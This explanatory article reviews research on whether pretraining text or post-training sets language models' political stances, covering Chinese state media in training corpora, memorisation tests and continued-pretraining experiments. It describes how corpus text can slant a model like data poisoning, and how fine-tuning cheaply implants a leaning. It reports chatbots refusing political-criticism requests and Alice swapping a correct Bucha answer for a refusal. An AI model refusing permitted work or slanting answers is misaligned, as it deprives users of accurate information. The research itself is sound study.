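# Whether pretraining or post-training sets a language model's political values

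## How political values enter a language model and how they are measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, learn from text to produce text. Their answers to political questions often take a side. An answer's stance is whether it supports, opposes or is neutral on an issue. A model's expressed values are the pattern of its stances across many questions, whether or not the model has an inner life. Developers first pretrain a model to predict a huge body of text, then post-train it to act as an assistant. Researchers disagree about which stage its political answers come from.

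In *I tested Russia's AI*, Samokhodskyi describes putting seven questions about the war in Ukraine, including who started it, to six chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, named Russia as the aggressor whenever the question was in English or Ukrainian, but in Russian it sometimes called the invasion a "special military operation" to protect the people of Donbas. The chatbots also differed within a single language. Alice, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex, told Russian speakers that Ukraine had started the war with Western backing, while ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok endorsed none of the Kremlin's claims. These four did hedge, however. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *Russia's war in Ukraine*, quotes Grok's reply that the question of who provoked the conflict "depends on one's perspective". Samokhodskyi's audit asked only seven questions per language,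 so the 29% of Russian answers in which DeepSeek used Kremlin terms is two answers, and Alice's 86% is six.

DeepSeek's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are presumably the same whatever language the user types in, so the Russian wording must have brought out something already there. That could be Russian news text from pretraining, or the result of uneven post-training if DeepSeek's staff corrected English answers more carefully than Russian ones. The difference between Alice and ChatGPT could have many causes, because almost everything about them differs, from the training text to the law the company answers to. A screen recording shows Alice writing a correct answer about the Bucha massacre and replacing it with a refusal seconds later, which suggests that a filter outside training acts on finished text. Samokhodskyi says on the audit's methodology page that it does not try to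 "infer causality", and the data would not support a causal conclusion.

### The stages of training

During pretraining, a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the correct token slightly more probable. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. The developer chooses which sources go into the corpus (the body of text used in a training stage) and what to filter out, but has little control over what people have written. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, an archive of more than 250 billion web pages.

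Governments can supply training text without dealing with an AI company. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, looked for state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or curated, in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl. They found it in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. The share was as much as 24% among documents that mention certain political leaders and institutions. State outlets often leave their articles free to read, while many independent papers charge. Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news domain and the rest had spread to other sites, so blocking official websites would leave most of this text in the corpus.

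Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given "Who started the war in Ukraine?", it might answer the question or continue with more exam questions. This makes its political values awkward to test.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer collects example conversations and trains the model to imitate the answers in them. The developer has much tighter control here because staff, contractors or another AI model write the examples to the company's guidelines. Political content can enter through what the examples say about topics such as Taiwan or abortion, and through their tone. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* cites an investigation of Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When asked about China, Qwen3 produced rules for itself such as "Keep the answer positive and constructive", but when asked about the United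 States, Kenya or Belgium, its rules were to stay neutral. A model's account of its own rules is weak evidence of where they came from, though these read more like instructions to an assistant than ordinary web text.

After SFT, developers usually have raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The raters may be paid workers or another AI model applying written principles. The developer then trains a reward model to predict their picks by giving each answer a score. This step can affect answers on immigration even if nobody writes a rule about immigration. For example, if raters keep preferring answers that hedge, the reward model will give those answers higher scores.

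Preference optimisation then uses those judgements to change the assistant. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The developer chooses the prompts in both methods. If they leave out a political topic, training doesn't directly correct the assistant's answers on it, although habits learned on other topics may carry over.

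Company policy and national law affect all of these steps. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says it aims for political even-handedness and reports a score of 94% on its own test (Osmonbekov, 2026, *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*). *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts* (2025) notes that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require models to uphold "Socialist Core Values". But a model's developer and the developer's home country don't fully determine what the model will do. Osmonbekov also reports a test by Meta's Oversight Board, which asked ten commercial models from American and Chinese developers to write political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused many of the requests, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

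### Language, country and two senses of "fix"

Calling a model "Chinese", or saying that it "leans Chinese", may refer to the language mix of its corpus, the language of the question, or the country of its developer. These can easily differ. Meta, an American company, pretrained Llama 2 on very little Chinese text. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 learned mainly from Chinese text, according to *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026). Users can question either model in Chinese or English.

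Some studies vary two of these at once. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, gave two American and two Chinese models the same writing tasks in English and in Chinese. On China-related issues, DeepSeek-V3 wrote purely favourable text 10.9% of the time in English and 30.2% in Chinese. Meta's Llama 3.3 did so 7.0% of the time in English and 16.7% in Chinese. The rise within each model is an effect of the task's language. The difference between the models is harder to explain, because Chinese and American developers are likely to differ in both their corpora and their post-training.

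The same government can also influence models in more than one way. Beijing's regulations bind companies that operate in China, but its scripted news can reach developers anywhere who download Chinese-language web pages. Waight and colleagues argue that the debate has focused on the regulation of companies and overlooked the text.

To say that pretraining fixes a model's values may mean that the values originate there, or that pretraining makes them hard to change afterwards. Bladon and Bent compare base models with their post-trained versions, which bears on origin. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) make a claim about persistence, writing that post-training "only reshapes style and format" and leaves the underlying values largely intact. Testing that claim requires retraining a model and seeing which values survive. A model could acquire a slant entirely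 in post-training and lose it after a few hours of further training, or pick one up from web text and keep it through all later training.

### The instruments

Many early studies borrowed tests made for people. Opinion surveys let researchers compare a model's answers with those of real populations. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, each with four options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and converts the answers into a position on an economic axis (left to right) and a social one (libertarian to authoritarian). *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the test because it makes large comparisons easy, but acknowledges that its fixed choices miss the nuance of open-ended answers. Voting-advice tools such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat match positions on campaign issues to parties. Other researchers have models predict votes on real parliamentary motions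 and compare the results with the voting record. Unlike the Political Compass Test, these last two methods compare a model with actual parties.

Researchers also write their own questions, and the scoring of these tests needs a close look. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, put ten questions such as "Is Taiwan a country?" to 17 models in Chinese and English. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty. Ko sits in Taiwan's parliament and did most of the scoring, so the test measures how far a model's answers are from a position that Ko holds. Ko reports that 15 of the 17 models were inconsistent between languages, but 15 is the number that fell short of full marks. In Ko's own results, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 Max each got the same verdict in both languages on every question, and Qwen3 Max failed all ten.

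In a forced-choice probe, researchers make a model pick one of two options and measure the probability it gives each. In one of Bladon and Bent's scenarios, a military aircraft from one country enters another's airspace and the second country shoots it down. The researchers ask which country acted more justifiably, A or B, and measure the probability the model gives to "A" and to "B" as the next token. They then swap the order of the countries and average the results, because some models favour whichever option comes first. They also ask which country acted *less* justifiably, which should flip the answer if the preference is real. They kept only the 31 of their 79 scenarios in which the answer usually flipped.

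The results are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two options' probabilities. Suppose China is option A, and the model gives A 60%, B 15%, and the rest to other tokens. The odds are 0.60 / 0.15 = 4 to 1 for China, and ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Now suppose China is option B, and the model gives each option 40%. The odds are even, and ln 1 = 0. The average of the two log-odds is about 0.69, which corresponds to odds of e^0.69, or about 2 to 1. On the log scale, half of the apparent preference for China in the first ordering was a preference for the letter A. Zero is neutral, +1 is about 2.7 to 1 in favor, +3 is about 20 to 1 in favor, and negative values mean the same odds against.

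In English, the base version of Qwen 2.5 had log-odds of −0.15 of favouring China, or close to even odds (0.86 to 1). The post-trained version had log-odds of +2.91, or about 18 to 1. Bladon and Bent call this an 18-fold shift, but 18 to 1 is the post-trained model's odds. The increase from the base model was roughly 21-fold (e^3.06).

The ratio means little if the model gives both letters a very low probability. The base version of Mistral 7B gave A and B a combined probability of 0.0004, so its score describes only a tiny part of its behaviour. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that a model with a neutral score may still have a preference that the probe failed to bring out.

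The remaining approach lets the model write freely and has people or another model rate the result. Lim and Röttger used realistic requests, such as a letter to the user's boss about a political issue, and rated each text on a scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals. People labelled 500 responses, and the researchers used the judge model that best matched those labels to rate the rest. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same question in Chinese and in English, then put both answers in one language. Nine assistants chose the answer more favourable to China without knowing which prompt language had produced it. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

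Pairwise comparison measures the language gap, or how much a model's answers to the same question differ between two languages, but not how slanted either answer is. A small gap can therefore be misleading. In *Model Audit*, the same team's rerun on 2026 models, DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers won only 59% of comparisons on China because its English answers were already strongly pro-China. Refusals also distort the results. Under the original protocol, a refusal usually lost to a substantive answer, so the rerun drops every prompt that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the prompts.

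### Why the instruments disagree

A forced choice rules out responses that post-training may have taught the model to give, such as declining to answer or setting out both sides. The probe then compares two options that the model might rarely have offered unprompted. In a free answer, a model that would pick "agree" can qualify its position at length. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that models answered the Compass differently when nothing forced them to choose, and that the answers also changed with the method of forcing and with paraphrase. Open-ended answers differed again. Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Tropes*, collected 156,240 answers to the 62 statements from six models. Llama 3 tended to agree with the statements when it had to choose. When it could write freely, it disagreed, refused or stayed neutral more often.

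Some answers are more stable. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models 24 questions in three wordings each. Eight of the nine reversed their answer on Kashmir in at least one wording, but none did on whether the Palestinians are oppressed. Only DeepSeek took China's side on the South China Sea, and it did so in all three wordings. A study that reports a single average over many issues therefore mixes stable answers with ones that can reverse when a word is replaced by a synonym.

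A model's choice between two options can change with the task it is part of, even though forced choices were expected to be more reliable than questionnaires. They need no shared scale, and swapping the options cancels any bias towards the first. Trhlik and colleagues collected more than 1.2 million decisions from five models, changing only the task around the choice: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a vlog script, or no task at all. When the models ranked countries on traits such as culture or democracy, 37% of the comparisons between two tasks showed a significant shift. All five models moved towards poorer countries in the vlog script and towards richer ones when the question stood alone, as it does in most audits.

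Repeating a test does not answer this objection, and a repeatable score can also measure something other than what its label says. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave three political tests to 26 models, ten times each. Differences between models accounted for around 90% or more of the variation in scores, so chance played little part. But the Compass's libertarian-to-authoritarian social axis had almost no correlation (0.05) with another test's measure of attitudes to authority. Its correlation with cultural progressivism was much stronger, at −0.64. A model that consistently scores as "libertarian" on the Compass may therefore just be giving progressive answers on cultural questions.

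## The view that the training text decides

During pretraining, a model gets better at predicting what people wrote. If most of the text on a subject favors one side, the most probable continuation will usually favor that side too. Some researchers therefore attribute a model's political answers to the slant of its training text. On this view, people who influence the public text in a language also influence the political values of models trained on it.

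Waight and colleagues, a team of political scientists and sociologists, apply this to governments. A government that controls the press adds text to the web, which newspapers print and other sites copy, and its censors remove criticism. Both effects reach any developer who downloads Chinese web pages. This resembles data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text to change how a model behaves, but it works even if nobody has that aim. In their Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team write that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models in the past, but they expect governments to try in the future.

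They expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a large amount of text, repeats its key ideas in the same words, and writes in a language that is scarce in the corpus and spoken mainly in one country. A company or a religious denomination could also meet these conditions. Results from the team's small study of public-health messages about national vaccine schedules suggest that institutions other than state media can influence models.

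Waight and colleagues claim that the training text has an effect of its own, which a developer may neither want nor notice. Their experiments test this claim, which is weaker than saying that the text determines a model's politics. They don't deny that developers also steer their models, and they mention xAI's admission that a change to its chatbot Grok had pushed it towards a particular political topic.

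### Early experiments with partisan text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, ran an early test of the idea. They used continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further on chosen text, on two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The text came from six corpora of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and posts from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political Reddit communities. They first removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful, because they wanted to test the effect of ordinary political writing.

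The researchers placed each model on the Political Compass, whose two axes run from −10 to 10, before and after this training. RoBERTa fills in missing words and can't write a reply, so they had it complete "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree". GPT-2 wrote replies, and another model judged whether each agreed with the statement.

Left-leaning text generally moved the models left and right-leaning text moved them right. In the clearest case, training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis, from the authoritarian half to the libertarian half. Most of the other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on the social axis and news moved it by 0.64. On the economic axis, news moved it more, by 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit. Feng and colleagues suspect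 this is because news often covers the economy, while political arguments on social media are more often about social issues.

They also split the corpora at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Most models ended up further from the centre after training on the later text than on the earlier, as one would expect if American political writing had become more polarised and this had carried over to the models.

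Feng and colleagues then tried to produce an extreme model by training RoBERTa on more partisan text for more passes, but this failed. The model stayed near the centre on economic questions and moved somewhat on social questions without approaching either end of the scale. They suspect that a model's original corpus is hard to outweigh because it is so much larger than anything added later. If so, the training text still matters a great deal, but adding a few more articles won't necessarily change the model much.

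Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the Compass concentrates on Western debates and that critics accuse it of a libertarian bias. The larger gap is that neither model went through post-training. The experiment therefore shows that partisan text can shift a model's political leaning, but not whether the shift would persist in an assistant built from that model.

### State text in an open corpus

Waight and colleagues first tested whether state text gets into training corpora. They assembled two collections of state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then compared both with the nearly 190 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX.

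To find copied text, they listed every run of five consecutive words in each document and measured how much two documents' lists overlapped using cosine similarity, which is 0 when the documents share no runs and 1 when they contain the same runs in the same proportions. They counted 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants checked this threshold by reading pairs of documents. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one judged that 85.6% involved copying, from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 94.8% did.

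By this measure, the overall match rate was 1.64%, but it was between 3% and 24% for pages that name particular leaders and institutions. Pages about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate, so the higher rates are specific to politics.

Most of the matching pages shared passages with a state article rather than reprinting it, often because a single web page gathers several unrelated items or because officials describe similar events in the same standard phrases. The ten domains with the most matches include the sites of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer, and a site for reading fiction. An article critical of the government could also match if it quoted a party communiqué at length. The 1.64% therefore measures how far the state's wording has spread, not the amount of pro-government opinion. It also leaves out the effect of censorship, since deleted documents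 can't be matched. Waight and colleagues think their figure underestimates the state's influence.

Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026) reports that state-scripted news was 41 times as common in the corpus as Chinese Wikipedia entries. That ratio compares pages that share text with state media to pages hosted at a Wikipedia address. The researchers also used the same method to look for text shared with a similarly sized collection of Wikipedia articles, and matched 0.13% of the corpus. On this fairer comparison, state-coordinated media is about 12 times as common. Even the lower ratio is striking, because Wikipedia is a standard part of training corpora.

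### What commercial models have memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training corpora, so outsiders can't search them in this way. But models memorise a small part of their training text, especially passages that occur many times, and users can sometimes get them to reproduce it. Waight and colleagues used this to test whether commercial models had been trained on Chinese state media.

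They picked the 1,000 20-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from the rest of CulturaX, and 1,000 that were typical of the rest. Many of the state phrases are party formulas, such as a call to follow Xi Jinping Thought and strengthen the "Four Consciousnesses". The ordinary phrases include disclaimers, such as a notice from the web portal Sina that republishing an article doesn't mean endorsing it. The researchers gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorised if the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one ending into the other, was less than 40% of the longer ending's length.

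The five models, from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high as their rate for the ordinary phrases. With a stricter limit of 20%, about half of the memorised state phrases still counted as memorised.

A model might complete a stock phrase correctly without having memorised it. *Hubble* (2025), which presents a set of open models built for research on memorisation, notes how difficult it is to tell from a finished model whether it memorised a sentence because the sentence was simple or because it was repeated. Waight and colleagues addressed this by measuring how predictable their phrases were. They searched a 5% sample of the Chinese documents in CulturaX for each ten-word opening, recorded every ending that followed it, and calculated the entropy

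H = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

where p(x) is the share of occurrences that have the ending x. If an opening always has the same ending, that ending's share is 1 and H is 0. H rises as the endings become more varied. It was 0 for 44% of the ordinary openings but only 6.47% of the state ones, and the median was 0.002 for ordinary phrases and 0.836 for state phrases. The state phrases were harder to guess, yet the models completed them at least as often.

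Waight and colleagues think that repetition explains this, because Chinese newspapers print the same script many times. Their counts fit this explanation poorly, since the median ordinary opening in the sample occurred 3,469 times and the median state opening only 89 times. However, the makers of CulturaX removed duplicate documents, which would hide much of the repetition of an article that dozens of newspapers had printed. The companies' own corpora may contain more copies.

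Standard phrases also appear on many kinds of website, so a model could have learned them without any state articles in its training data. To test for whole articles, the researchers took a random three-sentence passage from each of 6,499 scripted articles that at least thirty newspapers had printed on one day. Together, the five models reproduced 37 different passages, and Claude 3 Opus reproduced 26 of them. Several are condolence messages from Xi to foreign leaders, which follow a formula that a model could partly guess. Others contain details that would be hard to guess, such as the new lending and deposit rates in a report on the central bank's interest-rate cut of May 2015. That passage is good evidence that state news, or text copied from it, was in the corpus. But it has no political slant to pass on, and memorisation tests can't show that training on a text changed a model's answers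 to other questions.

The team reran the phrase test in 2026 on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Memorization Evidence*, their page on the results, reports that newer and larger models memorise more, and that models still complete state phrases more often than ordinary ones. Part of the increase could come from changes to the test. The original scoring compared only the start of a continuation with the real ending, whereas the new scoring accepts the best match anywhere in it, which can only raise the count. The team applied the new scoring to the old models too, but the old continuations were limited to 64 tokens and the new ones to 256, so newer models had more room to produce a match. The team also instructed the newer models to continue the text without comment. These changes make it hard to say how much memorisation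 has grown between generations. They matter less for comparing state and ordinary phrases within one model, since both kinds were tested the same way.

### Adding state news to a model

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a model whose weights Meta had released. Llama 2 had seen very little Chinese, and so probably almost no Chinese state media. The ideal test would be to train many large models from scratch, some with state media in the corpus and some without, but that would be far too expensive.

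They made three versions of it, each with a different set of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted;
- unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length;
- general web pages from CulturaX, matched by length only, after removing those that overlapped with state-coordinated media.

The researchers trained each version on 64,000 examples and saved a copy after every 6,400. They then gave every copy the same supervised fine-tuning on 6,706 general instructions, most of them in English, so that it could answer questions. They fine-tuned the original Llama 2 in the same way, for comparison. They asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and had GPT-4o choose whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to China.

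After a model was retrained on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, GPT-4o rated its answer as more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time, compared with about 50% if the training had made no difference. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so the retraining used no more than 3.3 million tokens, while pretraining uses trillions. The 80% figure measures how often the answer became more favourable, not by how much, but scripted news again had the largest effect when GPT-4o rated each answer on its own.

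All three kinds of text, including the general web pages, made the model more favourable to China. Some of the shift therefore comes from Chinese text in general, perhaps because people writing in Chinese tend to be kinder to China than people writing in English. Scripted news had more effect than unscripted news, although both came from state-controlled newspapers. This is the experiment's most useful comparison, because it suggests that the government's own wording has an effect beyond that of the Chinese press's general outlook.

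The researchers published some of the answers, all from the end of training.

| Text added to Llama 2 | Is China an autocracy? | Are China's local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent |
| General web pages | Yes, with a government led by the Communist Party | Yes, under a "multi-party system" |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it has a "hybrid" system | Yes, but the government may influence the results |
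| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy that reflects "people's democracy" | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |

The answers about autocracy vary consistently with the amount of state control over the training text. The answers about elections don't follow this pattern, because the model trained on unscripted news raised more problems than the one trained on general web pages. Single answers like these illustrate the shift, but the win rates over 144 questions are better evidence for it.

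The slant also spread to other languages. After training on scripted news in simplified Chinese, the model became more favourable to China when questioned in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and to a lesser extent in Korean. These languages, in that order, share fewer and fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. A change in how the model handles a token applies wherever that token occurs, so a Japanese question containing Chinese characters can bring out some of what the model learned from Chinese news. Shared tokens may not fully explain the spread, since traditional and simplified Chinese are the same language in different scripts. Answers in English also shifted, but less than those in Chinese. Whatever the cause, a commercial model trained on Chinese state media should be more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, and the team then looked for this gap in ChatGPT and Claude.

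### Why it matters that the slant survived

In the Llama 2 experiment, every version went through identical fine-tuning to become an assistant that answered questions. The versions still answered differently afterwards, so the differences must have come from the Chinese news text. Feng and colleagues could not rule out that fine-tuning would erase what a model had picked up from its training text. If it did, the slant of a corpus would matter to hardly anyone but researchers, because few people who use a chatbot ever deal with a base model.

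This also shows how a developer could release a slanted model without intending to. The instructions were meant to teach Llama 2 to respond to requests, not to correct its answers about China. A company that post-trains a model mainly in English, on tasks such as summarising and coding, might leave its political answers in Chinese much as they were after pretraining.

The experiment doesn't show that the slant would survive more thorough post-training. Its fine-tuning was short, and there was no preference optimisation to penalise one-sided answers. Commercial developers use far more post-training, and some of it deals directly with politics.

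### How far the experiment carries over

The order of training is the most serious difference from commercial practice. Llama 2 was trained on the Chinese news after everything else in its corpus. Later examples tend to have more influence on a model's weights, because each update can overwrite what earlier ones did, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A commercial developer would normally mix state media in with other text throughout pretraining, and the same 6,400 examples might then have much less effect. The team warned in Good Authority that the result should be interpreted cautiously for this reason, and in the Nature article they describe it as showing a "plausible mechanism".

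Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text, which gave the researchers a nearly clean starting point but may also have made the model easier to shift. A model trained on millions of Chinese pages about politics, including critical ones from Taiwan or Hong Kong, might have shifted less. Feng and colleagues' failure to make RoBERTa extreme is a reason to take this possibility seriously, though RoBERTa is a much smaller model of a different kind.

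The researchers also saved computing power by using LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. They varied the size of this set and got largely the same results. They repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model from Meta. Scripted news again made the answers more favourable to China, and the effect again spread to other languages, so the finding doesn't depend on a peculiarity of Llama 2. However, the replication used the same settings, so the new model was also trained on the Chinese news last and had the same light fine-tuning.

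The three kinds of text may not isolate the effect of state control. Scripted and unscripted news were matched on topics as broad as "local politics", so scripted articles may still have contained more about national leaders. The general web pages were matched only for length, and many may have had nothing to do with politics. None of the three versions was trained on independent political journalism in Chinese. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the shift came from state control and how much from training on any Chinese text about politics.

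Waight and colleagues also translated the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese and ran the experiment again. The content was the same, but the gap between the retrained models and the original became smaller. The researchers don't establish why, though fine-tuning in Chinese may have changed more of the weights that the Chinese news had changed. If translating general instructions into Chinese can weaken the slant, then post-training aimed at political answers could presumably weaken it further, or replace it with another.

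## The view that post-training decides

Some researchers think that pretraining leaves a language model close to neutral, and that the model acquires partisan or national preferences when a developer trains it as an assistant. A base model can continue a text in the voice of a socialist or a nationalist, depending on how the text begins, but an assistant usually answers in one voice. On this view, the model's political preferences come with that voice. If they are right, the developer is mainly responsible for a slanted answer and could correct it without changing the pretraining corpus.

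*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this view to American politics. The researchers gave the base and post-trained versions of three models dozens of policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of American voters, and scored the models and voters on the same scale. On the 2022 questions, the average strong Democrat scores −3.06. The base versions of Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 scored within about a point of voters who favour neither party, while the base version of Llama 3.1 70B was further left, at −1.73. All three post-trained versions scored about −2.75. The researchers conclude that post-training "introduced or substantially amplified" the partisan pattern.

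Post-training can amplify an existing lean rather than introduce one. Qwen moved 3.4 points during post-training and Llama only 1.0, so most of Llama's lean on these questions was already there. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), three base models also favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump, though less than their post-trained versions did.

Other comparisons fit the stronger version of the view. In *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), Faulborn, Sen and colleagues put 89 political statements to 11 models in 30 different ways. The base models averaged close to zero on a left–right scale, and the post-trained versions from the same three families were further left. However, one base version of Llama 2 came out moderately left-wing or strongly right-wing depending on how the researchers introduced the statement, so an average near zero doesn't mean its answers were moderate. *Quantifying Generative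 Media Bias* (2024) compared real news articles with model-written ones and found a significant political shift only in the post-trained models.

### Rozado's political tests

*The political preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) is an early and influential example of this comparison. In December 2023 and January 2024, Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests, ten times each, to 24 assistants, including GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Qwen. Most tests placed most assistants left of centre. On the Political Compass, they averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social one. The main exception was the Nolan Test, which classed most of them as centrists.

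Rozado then gave the same tests to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. They scored close to the centre, but so did a fake model that chose its answers at random, and the two sets of scores were mostly indistinguishable. On average, 42% of the base models' replies contained no valid answer, compared with 11% for the assistants, even though Rozado ended the prompts with phrases such as "I select the answer:". GPT-3.5 matched each reply to one of the test's options, and its matches agreed with Rozado's own reading 93% of the time for the assistants but only 56% for the base models.

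A score near the centre can come from moderate answers, or from left-wing and right-wing answers that cancel out. Rozado thinks the base models' scores came from answers that cancelled out, and calls these results "suggestive but ultimately inconclusive". The later study of American voters has better evidence. Its three base models also gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, but they mostly gave the same answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options, which a model answering at random would not do.

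In a final experiment, Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 into three models with chosen leanings:

- LeftWingGPT learned from publications such as *The New Yorker* and writers such as Joseph Stiglitz (7.6 million tokens in total);
- RightWingGPT learned from publications such as *National Review* and writers such as Roger Scruton (6.8 million tokens);
- DepolarizingGPT learned from a think tank and a book that try to integrate left-wing and right-wing ideas (17.1 million tokens).

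Each model also trained on answers to political questions that GPT-3.5 had written with the desired leaning. The first model moved left and the second moved right, as intended, and the third ended up nearer the centre. A developer can therefore give an assistant a political leaning cheaply. This doesn't show that any company has done so, and Rozado warns against reading it that way. The experiment also started from an assistant that OpenAI had already post-trained. The result is also compatible with the view that the training text decides a model's political values, since much of the training material was journalism and books, which are common in pretraining corpora.

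Rozado suggests two ways companies might have produced the same lean without meaning to. Raters may have followed instructions or cultural norms that weren't explicitly political but affected political answers. Or developers may have trained their assistants on text from ChatGPT, which already leaned left, though Rozado doubts that this could explain all 24 models. Rozado also allows that the lean may come from the corpus and become visible only after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning is politically neutral.

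Rozado later used open-ended questions in *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*. When asked for policy recommendations for the European Union, the assistants gave left-leaning responses more than 80% of the time, while the base models were only mildly left of centre. This fits better with post-training amplifying an existing lean than with post-training creating one.

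Newer assistants seem to lean the same way, but the size of the lean depends heavily on the test. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports on a *Washington Post* investigation of six leading models. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out, presenting both sides in 93% of cases. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias* describes a replication in which Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-wing arguments alone 38.0% of the time under the newspaper's setup. Removing the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompanied each question) lowered the figure to 9.3%, and removing fringe questions as well lowered it to zero. Some of what looks like a trained preference may therefore be a response to the tester's instructions.

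### Seven models before and after post-training

A May 2026 study by Bladon and Bent extends the argument from party politics to countries. They compared seven base models with the assistants their developers made from them. Four of the developers are Chinese (Alibaba, Zhipu, Baichuan and 01.AI), two are American (Meta and Google), and one is French (Mistral). The two versions of each model share a pretraining corpus, which avoids the main problem with comparing ChatGPT and Alice. If the test works equally well on both versions, any difference between them must come from post-training.

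The scenarios cover 28 pairs of countries, in English, French and Chinese. In the airspace scenario, an American aircraft enters Chinese airspace and China shoots it down. If a model picks China as having acted more justifiably, it may favour China, or it may favour whichever country is defending its airspace. Bladon and Bent therefore also reverse the roles, so that a Chinese aircraft enters American airspace and the United States shoots it down. A model that always favours the defender picks China in one version and the United States in the other, so its two scores cancel. If a model's log-odds of picking China are +2 when China is the defender and −1 when it is the intruder, they average +0.5, or odds of about 1.6 to 1 in favour of China across the two roles.

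The paired questions about which country acted more and less justifiably address a different problem, which is that a model might name China both times simply because the word is prominent in the story. As a coherence filter, Bladon and Bent kept a scenario only if its two scores had opposite signs in at least 70% of the 42 combinations of 14 models and three languages. Fewer than half of the 79 scenarios passed, but the threshold makes little difference to the results. At 50%, 75 scenarios pass and every reported effect keeps its direction. At 90%, only 18 pass and the post-trained Qwen's score is slightly higher.

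Qwen 2.5's odds of favouring China rose 21-fold, the largest shift among the seven models in English. In the table, positive numbers mean a model favoured China, and the last column gives the log-odds when the assistant had to explain its choice before giving it.

| Model | Developer | Change in post-training | Assistant's score | Score after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba (China) | +3.06 | +2.91 | +0.84 |
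| GLM 4 | Zhipu (China) | +1.36 | −0.10 | −2.47 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan (China) | +0.42 | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI (China) | −0.25 | −0.72 | −0.38 |
| Llama | Meta (US) | Away from China | −0.96 | −0.52 |
| Gemma | Google (US) | Away from China | −1.01 | −4.65 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral (France) | About −2.4 | −2.77 | −3.27 |

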